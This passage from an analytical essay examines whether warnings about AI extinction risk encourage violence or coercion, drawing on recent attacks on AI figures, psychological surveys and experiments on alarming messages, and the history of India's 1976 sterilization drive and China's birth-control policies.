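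Early accounts identified no suspect, so we can't say whether the attacker belonged to a group or was mentally ill. The note is the only evidence of motive, and it suggests a local dispute. People object to data centers because of noise, water use, electricity prices and the way companies get planning permission, and they would have these complaints even if nobody had predicted that AI would destroy humanity. There is no reason to assume that the attacker also feared extinction, though he or she may have. A shooting meant to frighten a politician into changing his vote is political intimidation, which doesn't require apocalyptic beliefs.

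An earlier scare was more closely connected to the movement against AI. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after it received information that a co-founder of Stop AI, a group that has blocked the entrances to the company's offices, might pose a threat. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and told the police that it feared for the safety of people at AI companies. He then disappeared, and no attack is known to have followed.

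Critics can fairly point out that this man was a central member of a group that exists to prevent extinction. But his break with the group began with a quarrel over money, and the other activists raised the alarm.

### A grievance about something that has not happened

Most people who attack a technology are angry about harm they think it has already done. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism, argued in April 2026 that fear of extinction is a distinct grievance because the harm has not happened yet.

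This is part of a broader theory about how AI might cause political violence even if no terrorist ever uses it. He discusses grievances that AI creates in the economy, politics and private life. Some people lose work or live beside data centers while others get rich. Governments may fail to regulate AI, or may use it for surveillance and war. People may lose a sense of who they are, or a chatbot may harm a relative. He thinks anger in all these areas grows because AI systems do serious harm when no person clearly made the decision, which he calls the accountability gap. The technology also changes faster than laws and courts can respond, so people may conclude they have no legitimate remedy.

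Veilleux-Lepage puts fear of extinction in the second area, along with failures of government, but treats it separately. Fear of extinction depends on a forecast, whereas workers who have lost their jobs know it first-hand. He therefore argues that the motive for violence depends entirely on believing that the threat is credible and that no peaceful way of stopping it remains. He also expects people with this motive to choose targets for their practical effect on AI development and to care less about symbolism.

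The argument implies that officials could weaken the motive either by persuading people that the danger is smaller than they think or by showing that governments can deal with it. The second approach would work even if the danger were real.

However, the grievance is distinct mainly compared with the others on his list. Fear of a future catastrophe had already helped to motivate the Toronto bombing of 1982 and the Mexican group ITS. The accountability gap also explains very little here, and the problem may be that the people responsible are too easy to identify. Somebody who loses a benefit because of an algorithm may not know whom to blame, but the heads of the leading AI companies are famous, and several have said publicly that their technology might cause human extinction.

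Moreno-Gama's alleged choice of targets only partly fits the theory. Killing a chief executive probably wouldn't stop one company, let alone its competitors, so the attack makes more sense as punishment or a signal than as a way to delay AI.

Veilleux-Lepage's article is theoretical, and he does not test his argument against data. He draws on historical analogies and a few early cases, nearly all from North America and Western Europe. He acknowledges the most obvious objection, that hundreds of millions of people have some of these grievances but fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. He replies that grievances are necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. That is reasonable but hard to disprove, since almost anyone who attacks an AI company will have a grievance against AI.

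In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (GNET, 2026), Abrams distinguishes extremists whose final goal is to destroy a technology, such as AI or the whole industrial system, from those who add hostility to technology to another cause. She argues that social media posts may draw people toward either kind of extremism, or let existing extremist groups exploit often legitimate complaints about AI.

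The distinction is helpful because a count that mixes the two will exaggerate the effect of the warnings. A neo-Nazi who adds AI to a list of enemies has not become violent because a computer scientist warned about extinction. But Abrams supports her argument with chosen examples of extremist content, which can show that such content exists and resembles older propaganda, but not how often it leads to violence.

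There have been so few anti-AI attacks that earlier movements may be a better guide than the AI cases. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) compares the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how and why new terrorist causes emerge. The closest precedents differ. Radical environmentalists burned buildings for years, while the much larger movement against nuclear weapons was almost entirely peaceful.

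### One suspect and more than 100,000 signatures

In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In late 2025 more than 100,000 people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. One person with a documented fear of extinction is accused of attacking someone because of that fear. Even if he had signed the 2025 statement, he would be one of more than 100,000 signatories.

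This figure is only a rough guide. Signing a statement takes a minute, and many people signed out of concern about jobs or children rather than extinction. If we counted only people who believe AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, the total would be smaller and the rate higher. We also don't know how many plots police have stopped. Most of this campaigning is less than four years old.

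Opposition to data centers is also overwhelmingly peaceful, and the shooting at Gibson's home is a very rare exception. Residents often succeed in blocking or delaying projects by attending council meetings, filing lawsuits and voting. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion worth of projects blocked or delayed between March and June 2025.

A low rate of attacks does not prove that warnings have no effect. Critics are right that nearly everyone who attacks AI's makers for endangering humanity will have heard a warning and believed it, but this is almost true by definition, since people who see no danger in AI have no such motive. One case is not enough to determine whether warnings increase the total amount of violence or only change whom a few dangerous people attack, which is the question that matters for public safety.

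### Incitement, despair or closed doors

People who condemn the attack on Altman disagree about what made it more likely. Garry Tan and Nirit Weiss-Blatt blame warnings about AI. They argue that if you tell enough people that a few executives are about to kill their families, someone will eventually act as if it were true.

This is plausible, but before attacking, believers would also have to think that violence would work. Yudkowsky, whose warnings are among the most alarming, has argued repeatedly that individual violence would be wrong and would not stop AI, since other people would carry on building it. That is why he wants an international treaty. A reader who accepts his whole argument has no reason to attack an executive, but writers cannot control which parts people remember, and a reader who accepts only his warning about AI might see a reason to attack.

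Others worry more about hopelessness. They think it is dangerous to tell people that nothing can be done, as some on both sides do. Some people who fear AI say that humanity is almost certain to lose, while some who build it say that its arrival is inevitable and that everyone else must adapt. In a 2022 post about how small he thought humanity's chances were, Yudkowsky acknowledged the objection that such plain talk might make people desperate.

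To turn to preventive violence, a person has to believe that disaster is nearly certain if things go on as they are, that peaceful methods have failed, and that violence might still change the outcome. Someone who was completely hopeless would see no point in trying to prevent the disaster. The title "Your Last Warning" and the appeal to Altman to redeem himself suggest that the author thought it was not yet too late. By the same reasoning, a campaign that gives frightened people a peaceful task may protect against violence, as the Church Universal and Triumphant's belief in prayer may have done.

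A third explanation is that people turn to violence when they cannot get their views heard. Robert Wright argued this after the attack, and Veilleux-Lepage's theory suggests the same. Gibson's case fits to some extent, because the councilman had backed a project that residents were protesting against. But the attack came only a few days later, and opponents of data centers elsewhere were winning. Moreno-Gama had been free to campaign peacefully and apparently did so for a while. No one had silenced the opposition in either case, though each attacker may have felt that it was achieving nothing.

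These explanations lead to different predictions. If warnings incite violence, attacks should become more common as the warnings spread, whatever governments do. If exclusion causes violence, attacks should follow political defeats and crackdowns on protest, and should become rarer when governments pass laws that campaigners want. Too few attacks have happened to test these predictions. Surveys can measure whether frightened people are more likely to approve of violence, but not whether they would commit it.

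### The label "anti-tech extremism"

Police have begun to use the label "anti-tech extremism" for cases like these. A common label would make such attacks easier to count, as Lubrano wants. It could also help police analysts notice a second attack inspired by the one on Altman, which they might miss if they saw the first as an isolated crime.

But the label could cover a man who feared extinction, a gunman who opposed a building project and a group whose members allegedly killed a landlord. An official who counted these cases together would see a growing movement, although they have different motives and no known connection. The word "extremism" also describes beliefs, and many law-abiding people, including some who build AI, believe it might cause human extinction.

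Federal prosecutors have so far used a narrower test. The U.S. Attorney said his office would treat the attack on Altman as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. American law defines domestic terrorism but doesn't make it a separate crime, so the decision would mainly affect the investigation and the sentence. The test requires both violence and intent, so a peaceful campaigner with the same fears would not meet it.

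Veilleux-Lepage warns that if governments treat opposition to AI as a security threat, they are likely to speed up the process he describes, because they will confirm that peaceful channels are closed. Canadian intelligence gave similar advice about doomsday groups in 1999. This danger is hard to measure, but a more immediate one is that activists will be less likely to report each other if they expect the police to treat them all as extremists. The police learned about the Stop AI co-founder because his fellow activists reported him.

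## Surveys and experiments on apocalyptic belief and alarming messages

Psychologists can study whether fear of extinction makes people in general more willing to accept violence or coercion, which the case of one accused attacker can't show. They can survey thousands of ordinary people and show a frightening message to only some of them.

### Five aspects of apocalyptic belief

The most detailed survey comes from Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They thought that earlier researchers had treated apocalyptic belief as a single thing, mostly by asking people whether the end was near. In six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States, they developed a 25-item questionnaire that measures five aspects of the belief. In mid-2025 they gave it to 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline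 and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They preregistered this main study, publishing their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data.

*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9 percent of participants in the main study agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers had recruited for religious variety, so the figure may not hold for the whole country. It is also unclear what people were agreeing to, since someone who dreads a nuclear war and someone who looks forward to the return of Christ could both have said yes. Matthew Billet, who led the study, told DW (*American apocalypse*, 2026) that some people mean human extinction, others the collapse of civilization or its transformation into a utopia, and others the destruction of the planet by something like a comet.

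Each participant then read about one type of global risk, which the researchers assigned at random. The risks were economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological, and the technological ones included AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. Their answers varied with their beliefs about the end of the world:

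| Aspect of belief | What it measures | How people with high scores responded |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw risks as more severe, supported more extreme action |
| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | Saw risks as more severe |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Supported less extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence the respondent has over it | Accepted more drastic intervention |
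| Emotional valence | Whether the end will ultimately be good | Tolerated more risk, supported more extreme action |

StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that these beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and 16 percent in how much risk they would tolerate. Both figures are equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4, which is fairly strong for a survey of attitudes, but neither concerns extreme action. Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) adds that the patterns remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

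In UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet says that people who think the end of the world is near still care about its problems. Resignation was more common among people who expected God to bring about the end. This distinction matters because warnings about technology usually describe a disaster that is near and that people will cause. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* says that people who believed the end was both near and caused by humans supported more extreme action.

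### What counted as extreme action

Participants could support three extreme actions: spending 10 percent of the country's gross domestic product on the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and the social order.

These actions have little in common except that they are drastic. Ten percent of GDP is about three times what the United States spent on its military in 2025, but a legislature could approve it by an ordinary vote, and supporting it would not make someone an extremist. Martial law is coercion by the state. Only the overthrow of the government suggests violence by citizens, and even that could mean a general strike. The question also measured support for these actions, not willingness to take part in them. A higher score could therefore come from a peaceful person who wants a huge budget for preventing pandemics or from someone who wants a revolution.

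The difference may help explain a result that puzzled the researchers. People who thought the end of the world would turn out well were more supportive of extreme action to address the risks, although we might expect them to let the disaster happen. Someone who expects a better world to follow this one might favor overthrowing the social order to get there, which would fit Wessinger's description of catastrophic millennialists. This is only a guess, and testing it would require separate results for the three actions.

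The study also can't show that apocalyptic belief causes support for extreme action. The researchers randomly assigned which risk each person read about, but nobody can assign a person's beliefs about the end of the world. People who already distrust the government may be more likely both to believe that everything is about to collapse and to want a new government.

Another survey linked pessimism about the country's future to lower political participation. In April 2024, Avery Goods, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, asked 2,053 Americans how dark they thought the country's future was and whether the country could overcome its problems. The most pessimistic third were about 10 percent less motivated to vote in that year's presidential election, and more pessimistic people were also less likely to attend rallies, donate or volunteer.

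This doesn't really contradict Billet's result. Goods's questions about an "apocalyptic mindset" combine gloom with helplessness, whereas Billet and colleagues measured how close people thought disaster was separately from their sense of personal control. A person can believe disaster is near and still think it is worth trying to stop. If both surveys are right, the people to worry about are those who have given up on elections but still think action is worthwhile, and we can't tell from either survey how many there are.

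### What frightening messages do

To test whether alarming messages have any effect, researchers have to give them to people chosen at random. They have done this most often with health advice. A fear appeal is a message that stresses the harm people will suffer if they do not follow its recommendation, such as to stop smoking or get a vaccine. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments took place between 1962 and 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015).

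On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who received a fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the appeals had no effect. The messages worked better when they told people that they could act and that acting would help, and when they asked for a one-time action. The evidence did not support some psychologists' expectation that very frightening messages would do worse than moderately frightening ones because people would shut them out.

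Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which they defined as the audience moving away from the recommendation. This does not prove that alarming messages are safe. Under that definition, if a campaign persuaded ten thousand people to quit smoking and led one man to burn down a tobacco shop, it would still count as a success.

Their result is still somewhat reassuring, because people generally moved toward what the message asked them to do. If warnings about technology work the same way, one that asks people to write to their representatives should mainly lead them to write letters. But fear appeals usually concern the audience's own health, and a threat to everyone may work differently. In a 1965 study included in the analysis, a threat to the listener's family was persuasive, with an effect of 0.84, while a threat to the nation had almost no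 effect, at 0.01. Each comparison involved fewer than thirty men, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think fear appeals make people defensive and succeed only in rare cases. Researchers also often measure what people say rather than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behavior. In that study, people shown a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people shown one without it.

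### Gloomy messages in 63 countries

Climate change is closer to technological catastrophe, and one experiment on it measured both opinions and effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage from a literary text.

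The researchers then asked participants whether they believed in climate change and whether they supported policies such as carbon taxes. They also asked whether participants would share on social media the fact that giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three could reduce food-related emissions by 60 percent. Participants could also do up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for particular combinations of digits, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

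Of the eleven messages, the gloomy one increased information sharing the most, by 12.1 percent. But people who saw it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also reduced support for climate policy among participants who doubted or only half believed in climate change.

Survey fatigue may explain part of the effect on tree planting, because the messages that reduced planting also took the longest and the planting task came last. After the researchers adjusted for time, five of the other approaches increased tree planting, but the gloomy message did not. The researchers also suggest that describing a disaster as overwhelming might make planting a tree seem pointless.

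Most people responded to gloom by doing something that took a few seconds, which hardly suggests that gloom turns many of them into militants. But the result on sharing means that alarming messages can spread well beyond their first audience. The more people a warning reaches, the more likely it is to reach someone dangerous, even if it makes hardly any of its readers more violent.

### Do extinction headlines distract people?

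Many critics of AI warnings worry less about violence than about distraction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this concern in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

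Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others saw headlines about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

The extinction headlines did make people take that danger more seriously. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The results for present harms were less tidy:

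- **First study:** People who saw extinction headlines rated AI as slightly *more* capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 on the five-point scale.
- **Second study:** They rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. This supports the critics, though it narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.
- **Third study:** Neither result held up. The rise in perceived capability was no longer significant after correction, and the fall in perceived impact disappeared.

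In the third study, participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the extinction story does not distract people from present harms, which seems right for the public's short-term worries.

But the critics were also concerned about institutions. Although a reader can fear two things at once, a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. An experiment that measures opinions shortly after people read a few headlines can't show whether years of talk about extinction took money or time away from other problems.

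### Does threat make people more authoritarian?

Psychologists have also studied whether fear makes people want a strong leader, and their findings give critics some support. After researchers reminded Americans of the September 11 attacks or the Boston Marathon bombing, participants were more willing to support tougher policing, surveillance and authoritarian leadership. In 2012, Immo Fritsche and colleagues found that reminding people in Germany and Britain of the harm climate change might do to their countries increased authoritarian attitudes.

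The way researchers measure authoritarianism limits what we can learn from this research. *Dangerous Worldview and Perceived Sociopolitical Control*, a study of economic threat, asked people whether "strong force is necessary against threatening groups". That question makes sense after a terrorist attack, but less sense when the danger is a faulty computer program or a warmer climate, unless people blame a group for it.

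Survey questions about danger can also reflect one political side's fears more than the other's. A standard scale of belief in a dangerous world includes items about crime and about God destroying the world, which tend to match conservative concerns. In one part of *Is the myth of left-wing authoritarianism itself a myth?*, half the participants therefore answered a version about environmental damage, war and lack of medical care. Researchers who use such a scale to test whether apocalyptic fear goes with authoritarian views should check which side's fears its items reflect.

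Research on whether alarm makes people more authoritarian bears more on securitisation, in which an audience accepts unusual state powers because it feels threatened, than on violent movements. Even if alarm does have this effect, that would not show that it makes people more likely to attack anyone. Authoritarian people want order and obedience, and would presumably want a man who firebombs a house locked up for a long time.

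### Beliefs and violent intentions

A few researchers have asked about violence directly. In 2020, after arsonists in Britain had begun burning phone masts, the psychologists Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 people there. They asked participants whether they believed 5G was connected with Covid-19, how angry they felt, and whether such a link would justify violence. People who believed the rumor tended to be angrier, and angrier people were more likely to justify violence and to say they might do something similar. The connection was strongest among the most paranoid participants.

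This is closer to the critics' claim than anything in Billet's survey, because the belief concerned a technology and the outcome was violence. But Jolley and Paterson questioned everyone only once, so they can't show whether belief led to anger or anger led to belief. The rumor also blamed people for a deliberate or concealed harm that was supposedly already happening. A scientist who warns that a technology might one day get out of control makes a different kind of claim, although a listener may turn it into a story about villains. Jolley and Paterson's results suggest that we should look at whether a warning angers people as well as whether it frightens them.

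In *Is a meaningless world easier to destroy?*, Snook, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined how violent intentions were related to very general beliefs about the world, such as whether it is dangerous, fragile or getting worse. Their seven studies included 2,245 people, many of them political activists, and some participants had already endorsed or committed violence. Only the belief that most things, including people, matter and have meaning was consistently related to violent intentions across four American ideological groups. People who held this belief were less inclined to violence.

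If the critics' theory were right, we would expect a clearer result for danger. The result is only indirect evidence against the theory, however, because a general feeling that the world is dangerous differs from a belief that it will end in ten years.

Snook and colleagues then compared prisoners in Kazakhstan and found that jihadist terrorists saw the world as less meaningful than murderers, rapists and other violent offenders in the same prisons did. In another experiment, Republicans who had endorsed the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol spent ten days on a photography exercise designed to help them see more meaning in the world, and their violent intentions fell. The exercise also reduced violent intentions in a general American sample, but it didn't increase that sample's sense of meaning, so it may have worked for some other reason.

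An apocalyptic message could strengthen or weaken a person's sense that life has meaning. Anders thought that nothing would follow a nuclear war, and someone who accepts that view may feel that nothing matters. But a person who joins a campaign to save humanity has a very important job, as does a sect member who expects to rule after Armageddon. Snook and colleagues did not set out to compare these possibilities.

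### Why a survey can't find the attacker

Studies of this size would probably miss violence that is rare but still serious. Suppose one in every million people who hear a warning will attack someone because of it. That would be a serious problem in a country of 300 million people, but researchers would have to survey about three million people to have a 95 percent chance of including even one attacker. The main studies described here had about 106,000 participants in total. If these had been ordinary members of the public, there would have been about a one in ten chance that they included an attacker.

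Researchers therefore ask about approval of violence, which is much more common than violence itself but is also hard to measure. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that surveys had exaggerated Americans' support for political violence, partly because some people answered without paying attention and partly because vague questions let respondents decide what counted as violence. Six careless respondents would make up one percent of a sample the size of Jolley and Paterson's.

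Critics reasonably reply that a small change in the average can produce a large change at the extremes. If willingness to commit violence follows a bell curve, and only people at least five standard deviations above the average ever act, then about one person in 3.5 million does. A warning that moved everyone up by 0.29 standard deviations, the average effect of a fear appeal, would raise that to about one in 800,000. Attacks would more than quadruple, even though no survey would find the people who commit them.

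The arithmetic is right, but it depends on untested assumptions. One is that willingness to use violence falls on a single scale and follows a bell curve even among the most extreme few hundred people in a country. Another is that the warning moves everybody by the same amount and toward violence. The 0.29 measures how far people moved toward what a message recommended, and most warnings about AI recommend something peaceful.

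These studies are more informative about policy than about attacks. The opinions of millions of people matter when governments decide how much to spend or what powers to take, and a shift of a few percentage points can change a vote. Attacks depend on a handful of people, who may differ from everyone else in ways that a questionnaire for the general public would not detect.

Researchers who study rare acts usually have to start with people who have committed them, as Snook and colleagues did in the Kazakh prisons. They could compare people who attacked laboratories or technology companies with other violent offenders, and ask both groups what they expected of the future and which warnings they had heard. They would need to check the answers against letters and internet posts from before the crime, because prisoners have had years to revise their explanations. So far, only one person is suspected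 of an attack motivated by fear of extinction from AI, and he has not been tried.

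## Policies defended by forecasts of catastrophe

A government can hurt many more people than an individual attacker can. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, officials in India and China sterilized tens of millions of people, many by force or under heavy pressure, and defended this with forecasts of overpopulation. In an essay in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor counts overpopulation as a technological fear because modern farming, sanitation and medicine had made population growth possible. These two cases are the best evidence that alarm can lead to coercion, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether officials acted because of the forecasts or used them to defend something they already wanted to do.

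### What Ehrlich predicted and proposed

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, did more than anyone else to popularize the fear. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he and his wife, Anne, drafted a book in about three weeks because the head of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, hoped to influence the 1968 presidential election. Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and thought India would be among the first countries to run out of food.

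*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) mostly asks readers to take peaceful action, such as having no more than two children, writing a letter a day to politicians and editors, and boycotting companies that sponsor television shows about large families. Ehrlich also invented fifteen "inalienable rights", including the right to eat, the right to avoid regimentation and the right to have grandchildren. He wrote that people could have all fifteen if they gave up the right to "irresponsible reproduction". Critics of alarm worry about this kind of argument, in which giving up one freedom seems minor compared with saving everything else.

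According to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*, Paul Ehrlich recommended compulsory sterilization for India and called it "coercion in a good cause". In 1971 he urged governments to make it a crime to have more than two children.

After Ehrlich died in March 2026, several writers blamed him for what governments had done. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* traces India's program to his passage about sterilizing all Indian men with three or more children. In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, the geographer Danny Dorling (2026) wrote more cautiously that the Ehrlichs' work "encouraged" the programs in both countries. Population Connection, which Ehrlich helped found, left open whether his work caused the programs. But one of its writers, Nater (2026), agreed in *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death* that he deserved criticism for being willing to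 consider coercion.

The Examiner reverses the order of events. In 1967 an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, suggested sterilizing those men, and Ehrlich later complained that the United States had not pressed India to go ahead.

### India before the Emergency

India began its national family planning program in 1952, sixteen years before Ehrlich's book. In 1965 Ashoka Mehta, one of the country's chief economic planners, called population control a war in which "some will get hurt", according to Confluence. Indian History Collective, drawing on the historian Matthew Connelly, describes the effort to limit Indian families as an international project that began decades earlier, when European and American elites grew worried about population growth in Asia and Africa. It also reports that Indian officials were using coercion before the 1970s campaign.

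Foreigners also pressured India and funded family planning there before 1968. During the drought of the mid-1960s, President Lyndon Johnson released American food aid in small installments, partly to make India do more about farming and birth control. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* says that policymakers and philanthropists "jumped on board" because of the fear Ehrlich had created. Its main example is Douglas Ensminger of the Ford Foundation, who designed and financed large family planning programs in India. But Ensminger ran the foundation's office there from 1951 to 1970, so he can't have needed Ehrlich to persuade him.

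The book therefore didn't start India's program, and its influence on the later campaign is hard to detect. This does more to defend Ehrlich than to defend alarmist warnings, because Mehta, Johnson and the Ford Foundation were reacting to much the same forecast as his. The economist Thomas Malthus had already predicted in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply.

### The sterilization drive of 1976

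On June 25, 1975, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, which lasted 21 months. A court had convicted her of breaking election law, and EBSCO describes strikes, drought, high inflation and mounting calls for her resignation. Population growth was not her reason for declaring it. Her government then censored the newspapers and held nearly 35,000 people without trial, according to India's Press Information Bureau.

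Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilization one of his causes. In April 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, announced a national policy that allowed states to make sterilization compulsory. He said India had too little time to wait for education and economic growth to bring down the birth rate. Two years earlier, he had told a United Nations conference that development was the best contraceptive.

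The economist Amartya Sen described this reasoning in The New York Review of Books in 1994. He distinguished a "collaborative" approach, which gives people schooling, health care and contraceptives and lets them decide, from an "override" approach, which takes the decision away from them. He argued that prophecies of doom strengthen the case for overriding people because they imply that the slower method won't work in time. If Sen is right, the danger of a forecast depends on how soon it predicts disaster. A government that expects disaster in five years rather than fifty may think it has no time to build schools and has to use force.

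The central government gave each state a target for sterilizations. NewsDrum's *Over 1.07 cr sterilised during Emergency, exceeding target of 67.4 lakh* gives the official totals:

| Year | Target | Sterilizations | Above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | 2,485,000 | 2,624,755 | 6% |
| 1976–77 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 91% |

Most of the people sterilized in the second year were men. *Male sterilization and violence*, a study of the campaign's lasting effects, dates the campaign from April 1976 to February 1977 and calls it a sharp escalation of the older program. A magazine passage quoted by PJ Media (2018) says many states required sterilization before people could get water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or a pay raise. Teachers could expel children whose parents had not been sterilized.

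Officials also used force. In April 1976, police in Delhi opened fire on residents resisting sterilization and the demolition of their homes, according to The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025). That November, police surrounded Uttawar, a village about 90 kilometers from Delhi, and ordered the men of fertile age to assemble. Al Jazeera's *India forcibly sterilised 8m men* reports that they pushed a man named Deenu and 14 of his friends into vehicles and drove them to a sterilization camp. Breakthrough Journal estimates that hundreds, possibly thousands, of men died from botched operations and infections.

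The next government set up an inquiry under a retired chief justice, J.C. Shah, to examine the abuses of the Emergency, including the use of force in family planning (India's Ministry of Home Affairs, 2025). The Luminary, a journal at Lancaster University, reports that the inquiry counted 548 complaints about the sterilization of unmarried people. One doctor testified that officials eager to fill their quotas routinely dismissed medical objections. An underground newspaper wrote at the time that old men and invalids were among those dragged to the camps. Sterilizing old men does little to reduce the birth rate, so some officials had evidently come to care only about meeting their quotas.

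### The election of 1977

Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. Sen writes that compulsory birth control was a major issue, along with civil rights, and that voters decisively rejected the compulsory program. We can't fully separate the two issues, since voters may also have been punishing her for jailing her opponents. But her party did worst in the northern states, where the sterilization campaign had been harshest, and much better in the south. The following year India carried out fewer than a million sterilizations.

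The drop is good evidence about causes, because the forecasts were about as frightening in 1974 and 1978 as in 1976, and India's population grew throughout. The difference in 1976 was that people could not refuse, complain in a newspaper or vote the government out. Gandhi had taken her emergency powers to stay in office, and her son then used them to curb population growth, which many respectable people considered an urgent problem.

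Alarm about population growth still made a difference. Without it, Sanjay Gandhi would probably have used his influence for something else, as he did with slum clearance, and foreigners would have had less reason to approve. Al Jazeera reports that the World Bank and the United States supported the sterilization drive with financial incentives. Robert McNamara, the World Bank's president, said in 1976 that India was "at long last" dealing with its population problem.

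The sterilization campaign did not noticeably slow population growth. India had 548 million people in 1971 and 683 million in 1981, and it fed them largely because farmers adopted higher-yielding wheat and rice. Officials came to direct family planning mainly at women. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* cites a 2015–16 survey in which 36 percent relied on female sterilization and 0.3 percent on male sterilization, although the operation is simpler and safer for men.

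### Births in China before the one-child policy

Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) show in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* that China was controlling births before it imposed the one-child policy in 1980, contrary to the common story that births were out of control until then. Mao Zedong said in 1957 that the country should plan births as it planned the production of cloth and steel. After 1970 his government began to enforce limits through a campaign called "later, longer, fewer". Couples had to marry late, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in the cities or three in the countryside.

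Local birth planning workers kept records of women's contraceptives and menstrual cycles. They harassed women who became pregnant without permission until the women agreed to an abortion, and threatened to deny the baby the registration it would need for rations and schooling. The average number of children per woman fell from nearly six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. Whyte and colleagues calculate that at least 70 percent of the total decline since 1970 came before the one-child policy.

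The number of operations, some of which were voluntary, also rose before 1980:

| Year | Abortions | Sterilizations |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 3.9 million | 1.7 million (women only) |
| 1973 | 5.1 million | 3.0 million (women only) |
| 1978 | 5.4 million | 2.5 million (women only) |
| 1979 | 7.9 million | 5.3 million (women only) |
| 1983 | 14.4 million | 20.7 million (women and men) |

China was therefore coercing people to have fewer children before anyone there made the computer projections that critics of alarm usually blame. White (2016) explains in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context* that the word "planning" protected the program politically. Communists had always rejected Malthus as an apologist for capitalism, but they could hardly object to a socialist plan. Premier Zhou Enlai, who set the first national target in 1965, was also impressed by how quickly Japan had reduced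 its birth rate. Neither the plan nor the Japanese example required anyone to believe that catastrophe was near. But the 1983 figures are far higher than any from the 1970s, so we still have to explain why the government went so much further.

### Song Jian's projections

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh attributes much of the change to Song Jian, a leading missile scientist and an expert in cybernetics, the mathematics of controlling systems through feedback. At an international conference in 1978, he became interested in the methods behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, businessmen and officials. The report used a computer model of how population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution affect one another. When existing trends continued in the model, the simulated world usually collapsed before 2100.

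Song adapted these ideas to China. He treated the population as a system to steer, like a missile, by controlling the number of births. He and his colleagues concluded that China's ideal population around 2080 was 700 million or less, well below its population at the time, and that women would have to average close to one child each to reach it. They warned that China was otherwise on course for 4.26 billion people by 2080, according to an article by the demographer Yi Fuxian in Taipei Times (2026).

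China had slightly under a billion people in 1980, so its population would have had to grow by about 1.5 percent every year, roughly its 1975 rate, to reach 4.26 billion in a hundred years. The forecast therefore assumed that growth would continue at that rate for a century, even though China's birth rate had just undergone one of the fastest falls ever recorded. White also says the scientists' data were faulty and inadequate.

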